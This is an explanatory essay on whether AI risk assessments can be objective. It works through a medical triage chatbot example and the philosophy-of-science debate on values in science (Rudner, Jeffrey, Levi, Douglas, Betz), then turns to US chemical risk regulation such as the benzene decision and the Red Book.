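# Can AI developers' risk assessments be objective, or do they always involve value judgements?

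## What a risk assessment contains and where values can enter

A risk assessment identifies the harms a product or activity could cause, estimates how likely and severe they are, and compares the result with a rule about how much risk is acceptable. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have carried out such assessments for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do so too, and they mostly assess themselves. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a provider (the company that develops a system and places it on the market) may in most cases check its own compliance, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026).

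The company that judges whether a system is safe enough to sell is usually the one that profits from it, so it has a motive to be lenient. Riskier systems also carry heavier legal duties, which gives companies an incentive to seek a lower risk class, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes. Bringing in outsiders does not always help. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite research on early audits in which the developer picked and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results.

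Some parts of a risk assessment may depend on value judgements, which are judgements about what is good, important or permissible that evidence alone does not settle. An outsider could check the factual parts by repeating the work and looking for errors. But if other parts depend on value judgements, a company could carry out every step honestly and still make those judgements on everyone else's behalf.

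### The stages, using a medical chatbot

Ziosi and colleagues, following international standards, divide the management of risk into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A chatbot that tells people how urgently to see a doctor makes a convenient example. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, and a month later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published an independent test of it. (Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency.)

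In the planning stage, the provider writes down what the system is for, who will use it, and the criteria for judging whether its risk is acceptable. The provider also has to decide which uses to consider beyond the intended ones. A company may state that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, but people with chest pain will ask it anyway. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage tools regardless of the disclaimer.

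Identification means listing what could go wrong. The chatbot might tell someone with an emergency to wait (undertriage), or send someone with a sore throat to a doctor unnecessarily (overtriage). It might also fail to show a crisis line to a suicidal user, or give worse advice to some groups than to others.

Analysis estimates the size of each risk. In many technical fields, "risk" means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by some measure of its severity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Analysts often measure severity by the number of deaths, and a different measure produces a different risk.

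The ChatGPT Health test provides some figures for probability. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 variants, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians had set the correct answer for each case on a four-step scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". Of 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. All 64 came from four written cases, covering an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis. In 128 further responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the chatbot never recommended too little care, so the 52% describes a narrow and difficult set of cases. Of 128 responses to clearly non-urgent cases, 83 (65%) recommended more care than the person needed.

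In the evaluation stage, the provider compares the estimated risk with a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk it may accept. Older industries have numerical criteria. In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI models rarely use such numbers. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company says stronger safeguards are needed. Many also look at marginal risk, the risk a system adds relative to a chosen baseline such as existing tools.

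If the risk is too high, the provider mitigates it, for example by retraining the chatbot to send every user with a doubtful breathing problem to hospital. Engineers call the risk before mitigation "inherent risk" and the risk that remains afterwards "residual risk". The provider then reassesses the system and repeats the cycle until the residual risk meets the criterion. If it never does, the product should stay off the market.

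### Three meanings of "objective"

A company that calls its assessment objective could mean several things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats separately.

In one sense of objectivity, an assessment is objective if it is true to the facts, so that the chatbot misses the share of emergencies that the assessment reports. In another, the result does not depend on who did the work. The encyclopedia's example is the height of the Eiffel Tower, 324 metres, which relies on conventions about units and instruments but comes out the same whoever measures it. An assessment has this procedural objectivity when its method is fixed and open enough that different assessors reach the same result. The third sense is freedom from moral and political values. The value-free ideal is the view that such values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports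 a claim. It still allows scientific preferences, such as those for simple theories or accurate predictions.

An assessment can have one of these properties and lack the others. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. On the same four emergency cases, the models undertriaged 17% of the time in the original exam-style format, which required a letter from A to D. The figure was 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered that same message with a single letter. Any laboratory could choose and publish one of these formats and expect others to get much the same number, but the three numbers cannot all be the rate at which these models give dangerous advice. Every free-text "miss" was a recommendation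 to see a doctor the same day, which the graders recorded as "24 to 48 hours". The researchers concede that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring. Their results do not refute the 52% for ChatGPT Health, which they did not test, but they show that a procedure can be repeatable without establishing the true rate.

A result can also be true and repeatable and still depend on a value judgement. The Nixon administration tied American social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would be automatic and the parties would no longer bargain over them. Officials who follow the index's method will get the same result, but the method rests on the contested ethical claim that whatever a consumer prefers is better for that consumer.

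The triage work contains a smaller example of this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 disputed chatbot answers. The physician agreed with at least one of the two automated graders every time about what the chatbot had recommended, but the physician's own choice of what it should have recommended fell within the test's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. The standard for a good answer was in dispute, and such a standard combines medical facts with a judgement about how much risk to a patient is acceptable.

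A result can be free of values without being true. For example, a scoring program with a bug has no moral commitments, but its output is still wrong.

### Four points at which values may enter

The provider has to decide **what counts as harm** before it can test anything. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 concerns harm to people, while the more general ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include lost revenue. With the chatbot, someone must decide whether needless worry is a harm, and whether a wasted appointment harms only the patient or also others in the queue. Such definitions can affect the figures. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, lists undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The tools and patients differed, but the reviewers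 suggest that the lowest rate may also reflect a stricter definition based on harm.

Values can enter a risk assessment through the way it measures and combines harms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. This measure of accuracy also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally important. A developer can correct for that by weighting one kind of error more heavily, but somebody must choose the weight. The researchers note that even assuming a valid weight exists is a value judgement, because it implies that a death can be traded against the efficiency of a health system.

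Suppose that 1,000 people use the chatbot, of whom 20 have emergencies and 500 need no doctor, and suppose (unrealistically) that its error rates are the same as in the test. The chatbot then misses about 10 emergencies and causes about 324 needless appointments. Engineers find a change that halves the missed emergencies but causes 100 more needless appointments. The change is an improvement only if one missed emergency is worse than about 19 needless appointments. Most people would readily say that it is, but that is still a moral judgement, and they would begin to disagree if the ratio were 1 to 5,000. Ramaswamy and colleagues call undertriage the more consequential error, which ranks the two errors but doesn't specify how many needless appointments would be as bad as one missed emergency.

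Even scoring a single answer leaves room for choice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of urgency in 77.3% of responses, or 88.7% counting other answers that the researchers had marked in advance as acceptable. Adding up harms of different kinds is harder still. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, physical injury, erosion of trust and violations of rights, and find that developers' safety policies often leave out how to combine such risks into an overall verdict.

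**How much evidence is enough.** Part of this question is arithmetic. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each of *n* independent test prompts, the chance that the test finds no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 299, that chance is just under 5%. So Kaur (2026) can state in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean results keep the rate of false certification below one in twenty. For harms that occur once in 100,000 prompts, meeting the same standard takes about 300,000 clean results. Kaur concludes that the limit of what a test can prove can be calculated and is not merely a matter of judgement.

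That is right about the formula, but someone has to choose its inputs. They decide to rule out a harm rate of 1%, although at that rate a million conversations would contain 10,000 harmful answers. They also decide to accept a one-in-twenty chance of passing a dangerous model. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

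Standards bodies refer to values when they define acceptable risk. The 2013 entry for *tolerable risk* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Slides from SFRP (2022), the French radiation protection society, report that the 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses the same definition and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but they cannot use the same methods to determine whether 1 in 10,000 is too often.

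The definition leaves open who may speak for society. In aviation, a public body, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies largely write their own criteria. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, asks who should define risk, who should evaluate it and by which rules, and when it is ethically acceptable to impose it on a society.

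### The main positions

Few people deny that setting a limit on acceptable risk involves value judgements. Philosophers mostly disagree about the role of values in the earlier work of gathering and judging evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on objectivity sets out the main positions.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide how bad it would be to be wrong.

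Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Gregor Betz defended a related view in 2013, that scientists can largely avoid moral judgements if they state their uncertainty carefully enough.

Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists accept shared standards of inference when they join a profession. A shared rule for when evidence is sufficient leaves individual scientists little room to apply their own values, though the community may have built values into the rule.

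Defenders of the value-free ideal, such as Hugh Lacey, think it protects against personal and institutional interests. The ideal can guide research in this way even if nobody fully achieves it.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas argues that reasoning within science needs moral values and that science can still be objective. On her account, values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they may never replace evidence.

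## The argument that calling a system safe requires a value judgement

Most later writers on this question start from Richard Rudner's article *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". Rudner argued that value judgements are part of the scientific method itself, so even a perfectly unbiased scientist has to make them. Other critics of value-free science had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have biases, but Rudner thought these arguments were weak. Defenders of value-free science could answer that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work starts, and that bias is a fault good scientists try to reduce.

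### Rudner's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as part of their job, make value judgements.

Rudner's main examples come from factory quality control. People want a lot of evidence before they accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill patients. They need much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that level of confidence was high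 enough.

Rudner's argument is about what accepting a hypothesis involves, and he did not mean it as a description of what scientists think about at work. A laboratory may use the same significance level every time out of habit, but that level still affects how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real effects. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that lists three levels in common use (5%, 1% and 0.3%) and says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

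### Two examples with numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model, and its assessors agree on the probability *p* that the model is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss if the company releases a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit lost if it withholds a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *pL*, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Release has the lower expected loss when

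*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Now let *p* be 0.5%. An assessor who thinks *L* is 99 times *B* has a threshold of 1/100, or 1%, and releases the model. A colleague who thinks *L* is 999 times *B* has a threshold of 0.1% and withholds it. They agree on the probability and disagree only about how bad the two mistakes are. More testing could end the dispute in practice, since both would release the model if *p* fell below 0.1% and withhold it if *p* rose above 1%. If *p* stayed between those figures, they would still disagree because of their values.

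This is ordinary decision theory. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) uses the same method to decide whether to skate on a frozen lake, and notes that only the ratios between the gains and losses matter.

The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that *L* is 999 times *B* for society as a whole, but the company would bear only a tenth of the harm and receive all of the benefit. If it counted only its own losses and benefits, it would put *L* at about 100 times *B*, set a threshold of about 1%, and release the model, even if it had reported every test accurately.

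Minimising expected loss is itself a choice. Jeffrey discusses an alternative from the statistician Abraham Wald, the minimax rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An assessor who followed it here would withhold the model whenever *L* was larger than *B*, however small *p* was. Jeffrey considers the rule far too pessimistic as a general policy, but he concedes that maximum caution is sometimes wise and that he has no account of when.

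In another example, a company's policy requires a failure rate below 1%, and its model fails none of 300 independent tests. By the arithmetic that Kaur applied to 299 tests, an assessor who works at 95% confidence can conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. At 99% confidence, the assessor can conclude only that it is below about 1.5%, and would need 459 tests without a failure to lower that limit to 1%. At the strictest of the three levels that Rudner mentions, the limit is about 1.9%. The model therefore meets the policy at 95% confidence but not at the stricter levels.

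### Values in the earlier stages

Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that researchers also face inductive risks earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

Her main case is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They had dosed rats for two years, and regulators later relied heavily on the slides of the rats' livers. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides. Of the 50 female rats on the middle dose, the original report recorded liver tumours in 20. A reviewer working for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 counted 27, and a panel that a contractor assembled for the paper industry in 1990 counted 9. The panel's seven members used a new classification system and still disagreed,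 so they decided by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation.

A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is. One who classes them all as cancers protects the public better but may impose needless costs on industry. Researchers would normally deal with this by hiding each rat's dose, but pathologists could recognise other damage in the livers of rats on the two higher doses, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups. Douglas concludes that the pathologists could foresee the consequences of their errors and so had a duty to take those consequences into account.

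The three counts show that experts disagreed, but not that values caused the disagreement. Douglas's claim is about how pathologists ought to reason when they are unsure how to read a slide. Her case also shows that a regulator who reads "9 of 50" cannot tell how many growths were borderline or which way the panel tended to classify them. People who grade chatbot answers face similar choices. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the graders recorded "24 to 48 hours" for advice to see a doctor the same day.

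Interpreting the results raised the same difficulty. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. That could mean dioxin is harmless in small amounts, or that 50 rats are too few to reveal a 1% rise in cancer. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

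Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In the direct role, researchers make a choice because of a value alone, as when they refuse to experiment on people without their consent. In the indirect role, they use values to weigh the consequences of being wrong when the evidence leaves room for doubt. Douglas accepts only the indirect role in judging evidence, because wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. On this view, an AI company may require 459 clean tests instead of 300 because a missed danger could kill people, but it may not count a failed test as a pass because a delay would be expensive.

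A company might settle for 95% confidence because wrongly withholding a safe model would cost it a quarter's revenue. Lost revenue is a real consequence of error, so this reasoning has the indirect form that Douglas permits, although most outsiders would object to it. Her distinction rules out wishful thinking but leaves open whose losses should count. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that the distinction fails because it needs a further standard for telling good uses of values from bad ones.

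Douglas also accepts that some research needs no moral value judgements, either because the chance of error is tiny or because an error would affect nobody outside the field (she mentions work on beams of atoms). Few assessments of widely used AI systems meet either condition.

### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey rejects the first step of Rudner's argument. On his view, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all.

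Jeffrey imagines a batch of polio vaccine that tests show is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too low to justify inoculating children. No single verdict suits both the vet and the doctor, and the doctor's stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to tell both of them the probability and let each decide what to do. The idea applies well to general-purpose AI models, since one person may use a model to draft emails and another to check drug doses.

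But test results alone don't determine the probability that Jeffrey wants scientists to report. Suppose that a dangerous model fails 1% of tests and a safe one never fails. After 300 clean tests, an assessor who started with a 50% probability that the model was dangerous should lower it to about 4.7%, while one who started at 10% should lower it to about 0.5%. Their disagreement need not be a moral one. Jeffrey was aware of the problem, and noted that influential statisticians thought there was often no justified way to assign such probabilities. Numerical risk models, such as those for AI-assisted cyberattacks, are meant to supply them.

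Rudner had already considered this objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and so is still accepting hypotheses. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept that kind of hypothesis either. He has a point, because a person can be fairly confident that it will rain without reaching any conclusion about their own confidence. Yet Jeffrey considered Rudner's answer one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that they might be fatal to it.

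Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees with the critics of Rudner's original argument but repairs it for people who advise governments. Her repair concerns the format in which advisers have to report their views. Suppose a regulator's form has one box for risks below 1% and another for risks of 1% or more, and the assessors' estimates run from 0.3% to 3%. They have to tick a box, and they can reasonably consider which mistake would do more damage. Steele also strengthens Rudner's answer to Jeffrey by distinguishing private from public decisions. Someone can hold a degree of belief privately without doing anything, but publishing it is an act that other people will rely on.

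Steele's argument is strongest when assessors have to report risk in a crude format that someone else has chosen. Much of the problem disappears if they can write a range such as "between 0.3% and 3%".

Douglas's objection is harder to avoid. She points out that scientists take many inductive risks before they arrive at any probability, and that the people who receive the number never learn of them. Jeffrey's division of labour also needs one party to report the probability and another to choose the threshold, but a provider that assesses its own model has to do both.

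### Caution as a scientific value

In his 1960 essay *Must the scientist make value judgements?*, Isaac Levi argued that scientists do accept hypotheses and can do so without consulting their moral values. Scientists need some minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, but Levi thought the standards of scientific inference can set it. Once scientists have committed to those standards, they don't need to make any further value judgements.

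Levi later worked out such a standard in his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. As Seidenfeld describes the theory in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, a scientist weighs avoiding error against gaining information. A number *b* between 0 and 1 represents the scientist's boldness. If a question has *k* possible answers, the scientist rejects every answer whose probability is below *b*/*k*. If the two possible answers are "dangerous" and "safe", and the probability of danger is 0.5%, a scientist whose boldness is above 0.01 rejects "dangerous" and concludes that the model is safe. A more timid scientist suspends judgement, and neither of them considers how many people the model might hurt.

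Levi also separates accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, applies this distinction to Rudner's drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, and would perhaps take it in a life-or-death emergency, but still oppose its general use until it has been tested more. Audi also argues that Rudner's fourth step confuses how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis with whether the hypothesis is acceptable. He grants that choosing a standard of acceptability involves evaluation, but argues that Rudner did not show that the evaluation has to be moral.

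Uygun Tunç and Tunç defend a similar position today. Scientists use a significance level to decide whether a result is more than noise, and accept a broader theory only after several methods have ruled out the alternatives. Uygun Tunç and Tunç think that evidence will eventually resolve most scientific disagreements, but that disagreements about social values may never end. If values set the standard of evidence, people with different values could no longer agree on the findings. That would be a loss, particularly when the values are those of a company selling a product.

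However, this defence does not settle how bold a scientist should be. In 1960, Levi took no position on whether the standards of inference require every scientist to use the same minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis. There is also a dispute about whether scientific values can be separated from moral ones, which Douglas calls the boundary challenge in *Values in Science*.

The more serious problem for AI companies is that releasing a model is an action. Audi holds that whether to put the drug into general use is a question for the scientist as a "responsible moral agent", and whether to release a model is the same kind of question. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also separate scientific from practical decisions, and allow that a narrower version of Rudner's argument may apply to scientific policy advice. So Levi's distinction may keep values out of a company's research findings, but it doesn't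 give the company a value-free way to decide whether to release a model.

### Hedging until the claim is almost certain

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, begins with a political reason for keeping moral values out of science. In a democracy, legitimate institutions should choose society's goals, not a handful of experts who build their own values into the facts. This worry applies at least as much to the staff of a private company.

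Betz thinks Rudner and Douglas are right about scientists who have to give plain answers, but scientists can give hedged ones. They can report a range, run the analysis with several models, or state what follows if the reader accepts a certain chance of error. The company with 300 clean tests could report that the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and below about 1.5% with 99% confidence. Both statements are correct whatever the reader's values are.

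Douglas anticipated this in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, in a passage that Betz quotes. She argues that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so a scientist still has to judge whether it is accurate enough, and that judgement depends on how bad the consequences of an error would be. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as well established as the facts that plutonium is toxic and that coal burns. Those could in theory be false too, but no policy-maker needs to worry about that. His real-world example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors report only that scientists understand a process poorly. They give a full probability distribution only at the highest.

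This is probably the best reply to Rudner. It works well for individual findings such as the 300 tests, but less well for a whole assessment. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible analyses, and a company testing a model makes many more than ten choices. Betz grants that scientists may lack the resources to state every uncertainty, and he sees value-free science as an ideal to approach as closely as possible.

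Critics also question Betz's stopping point. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims and that the objection from inductive risk still applies to its work. The phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where the standard is high because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. Betz can say that nearly everyone already uses his standard, which makes it less personal, but people may have settled on it because of the harm mistakes usually do them.

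Hedging can also make a claim useless. "It is possible that this model is dangerous" is true of almost any powerful model, so it would not help anyone decide whether to release a particular one. Betz thinks statements of mere possibility can matter for policy, for example in planning for the worst case. He acknowledges a separate concern that very careful advice might lead to worse decisions, which he says needs empirical study.

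Betz does expose a gap in Rudner's reasoning. When the evidence does not settle a question, scientists do not have to consult their values, because they could roll a die instead. Magnus (2018) calls this the randomizer reply. But a company that tossed a coin to decide about a possibly lethal product would be acting irresponsibly, so the reply does not refute Douglas's claim that scientists *ought* to consider the consequences of error.

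### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Jeffrey, Levi and Betz are all concerned with uncertainty. There is a separate argument that would apply even if nobody were uncertain about anything.

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for a concept that both describes and evaluates something. "Cruel" is a common example. Hilary Putnam and John Dupré have used such concepts to argue that science cannot fully separate facts from values. Betz calls this the semantic critique and says his own defence does not answer it.

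Calling an effect "harm" involves a value judgement. Suppose a company knew every effect of its chatbot on every user, and found that some users talked to it for hours a day, saw less of their friends and reported being happier. Whether the chatbot has harmed them depends partly on what makes a life go well, which more data on the same users would not settle. Adding a probability would not settle it either, because "there is a 99.5% probability that the model causes no harm" still depends on what counts as harm.

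A company can define "safe" by listing the outputs it considers harmful, which graders can then count without making any moral judgement of their own. This is good practice, and it can give an assessment procedural objectivity. But someone still had to judge which outputs belonged on the list, and a customer who reads that the model is "safe" will take that to mean more than a low score against it.

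In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) find the same difficulty in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. They draw on the long dispute over IQ tests to identify ethical risks in technical decisions about what a benchmark measures.

### What survives in an AI company's assessment

Philosophers have also applied inductive risk to machine learning. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) identifies value judgements in the choice of training data and in decisions about how much each type of error matters. Justin Biddle's 2020 article on predicting reoffending, cited in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), deals with trade-offs between types of error in criminal justice, where the dispute over the COMPAS tool was about error rates.

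*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how people's lives would turn out. The scores suggested that such outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may miss the chance to make their policies more effective. If people wrongly conclude that lives are highly predictable, governments may waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help. The paper holds that weighing these risks inevitably involves value judgements, but it still uses evidence and reasons to conclude that the results are an important caution for anyone developing such policies.

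The argument applies to some sentences in a company's safety report more than others. "The model failed none of 300 tests" is a factual claim once the company has defined failure, though values may have influenced that definition and the grading of borderline answers, as they could have with the rat livers. "The failure rate is below 1%" also depends on a level of confidence, but the company can follow Betz and report the result at several levels.

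By contrast, "The model is safe enough to release" expresses a decision. Jeffrey and Betz would leave that decision to someone other than the scientist, and Audi treats it as a moral question. None of the three offers a way to make it from evidence alone, so if the provider makes it, the provider's values will influence it.

Rudner thought that objectivity was still possible, but that it required scientists to be precise about their value judgements, because no one could control judgements made unconsciously. An AI company could follow this advice by publishing its estimate of *p* together with the threshold it used. If *p* is 0.5%, the break-even point is where *L* is 199 times *B*. A reader who thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 500 times as bad as withholding a safe one could accept the company's evidence and still conclude that it should not have released the model.

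## United States chemical regulation and the attempt to separate science from policy

American regulators of toxic chemicals have tried for more than forty years to follow a version of Jeffrey's proposal that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Scientists estimate how many people a chemical would harm, and officials then decide whether that is too many and what to do about it.

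Older methods of setting chemical limits mixed science with policy. Toxicologists looked for the highest dose that did animals no visible harm, then divided it by a safety factor to get a permitted dose for people. This did not provide an estimate of how many people would fall ill, and the size of the factor depended on both biological knowledge and a judgement about how cautious to be. The method was also poorly suited to carcinogens, because many scientists doubted that any dose of one was completely safe.

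### The benzene decision

Benzene is an industrial solvent that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown that any level of a carcinogen was safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The oil industry challenged the new limit, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene decision.

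Five justices voted against the limit, though not all for the same reasons. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk. OSHA first had to show that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing limit of 10 parts per million, and it had not estimated that risk.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and the opinion drew no line between them. It required OSHA to have substantial evidence for the size of a risk, but treated whether a risk of that size was significant as largely a question of policy. It also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions about uncertain data, as long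 as reputable scientists supported them.

The justices disagreed about how much of this choice to leave to an agency. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist wrote separate opinions. Burger thought the Secretary of Labor had wide discretion to decide which risks are significant after properly considering the facts. Rehnquist objected that Congress had given the Secretary too little guidance.

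OSHA reissued its benzene limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. In 1985 it had decided against a lower dust limit for cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and recommended that doctors monitor the workers. But according to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence that a lower limit would reduce a significant risk.

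### The Red Book

Congress also wanted to know whether it should take risk assessment away from the regulatory agencies. A committee of 14 people from universities, industry, a trade union and elsewhere answered in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book.

The committee defined risk assessment as the use of facts to establish how a hazard affects people's health. Risk management is the choice between regulatory options, which also takes in costs, engineering and politics. On these definitions, deciding how much risk is acceptable belongs to risk management, and the committee said plainly that it requires value judgements. It divided risk assessment into four steps:

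1. **Hazard identification:** does the chemical cause the illness?
2. **Dose-response assessment:** how does the probability of illness change with the dose?
3. **Exposure assessment:** who takes in the chemical, how much and for how long?
4. **Risk characterisation:** given the answers to steps 2 and 3, how many people will fall ill, and how uncertain is that number?

Suppose each microgram of a chemical per day adds 2 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, and 5 million people take in 3 micrograms a day. A risk assessment would predict about 30 extra cancers, and an official would then decide whether to restrict the chemical.

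The Red Book committee thought that risk assessment involves policy as well as science, although people often summarise its report as saying that assessment is science and risk management is policy. It found many points in an assessment, including 25 in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment, where the evidence doesn't settle how to proceed and the assessor has to choose between several plausible "inference options". One example is whether to count benign tumours as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. Some benign tumours probably become malignant and others probably don't, so counting them all is usually the more cautious choice. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and distinguished them from the wider social and economic policy in risk management.

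### From high doses in rats to low doses in people

Studies of people give the best evidence about whether a chemical causes cancer, but they exist for few chemicals, so assessors mostly rely on rats and mice. In a typical test of the time, one group of animals received the highest dose they could tolerate, a second received half as much and a third received none. Testers use high doses because a rare effect would probably not show up in a small group. Even the largest study the committee knew of, with 24,000 animals, could only measure the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%. Regulators often care about risks of 1 in 100,000 or less, so assessors fit a curve to the high-dose results and extend it to lower doses.

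Several curves can fit the same results. Suppose that 10 milligrams of a chemical causes tumours in 10% of rats, and that rats never get these tumours otherwise. If the risk is proportional to the dose, it falls to one in a million at 0.0001 milligrams. If the risk is proportional to the square of the dose, it falls to one in a million at about 0.03 milligrams, roughly 300 times as much. At half the original dose, the first curve predicts tumours in 5% of rats and the second in 2.5%. In a group of 50 rats that is a difference of about one animal, so the test could not show which curve is right.

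The committee's real example was dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen. A 1981 report had used three models to estimate the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million:

| Model | Assumption about cancer | Dose (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | A single event can start it | 0.03 |
| Multistage | It develops through a series of stages | 0.04 |
| Multihit | It takes several events | 2.7 |

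The highest estimate is 90 times the lowest. Under the one-hit model, risk is almost proportional to dose at these low levels, so 1 part per billion would give cancer to about 33 rats in a million, compared with fewer than one in a million under the multihit model. An official who accepts risks up to one in a million would therefore restrict the chemical if they used the one-hit model but permit it if they used the multihit model.

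These figures apply only to rats. Assessors can convert a rat's dose to a human dose by body weight, surface area or other methods, and the committee reported that this choice can change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35.

Scientists can rule out some curves on biological grounds. The committee thought most experts would reject any model in which risk falls more slowly than the dose. It thought it plausible that a chemical could have a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm, but this could not be confirmed at the time. The 24,000-animal study had seemed to show a threshold for bladder tumours, but when analysts plotted the data on a finer scale, tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses.

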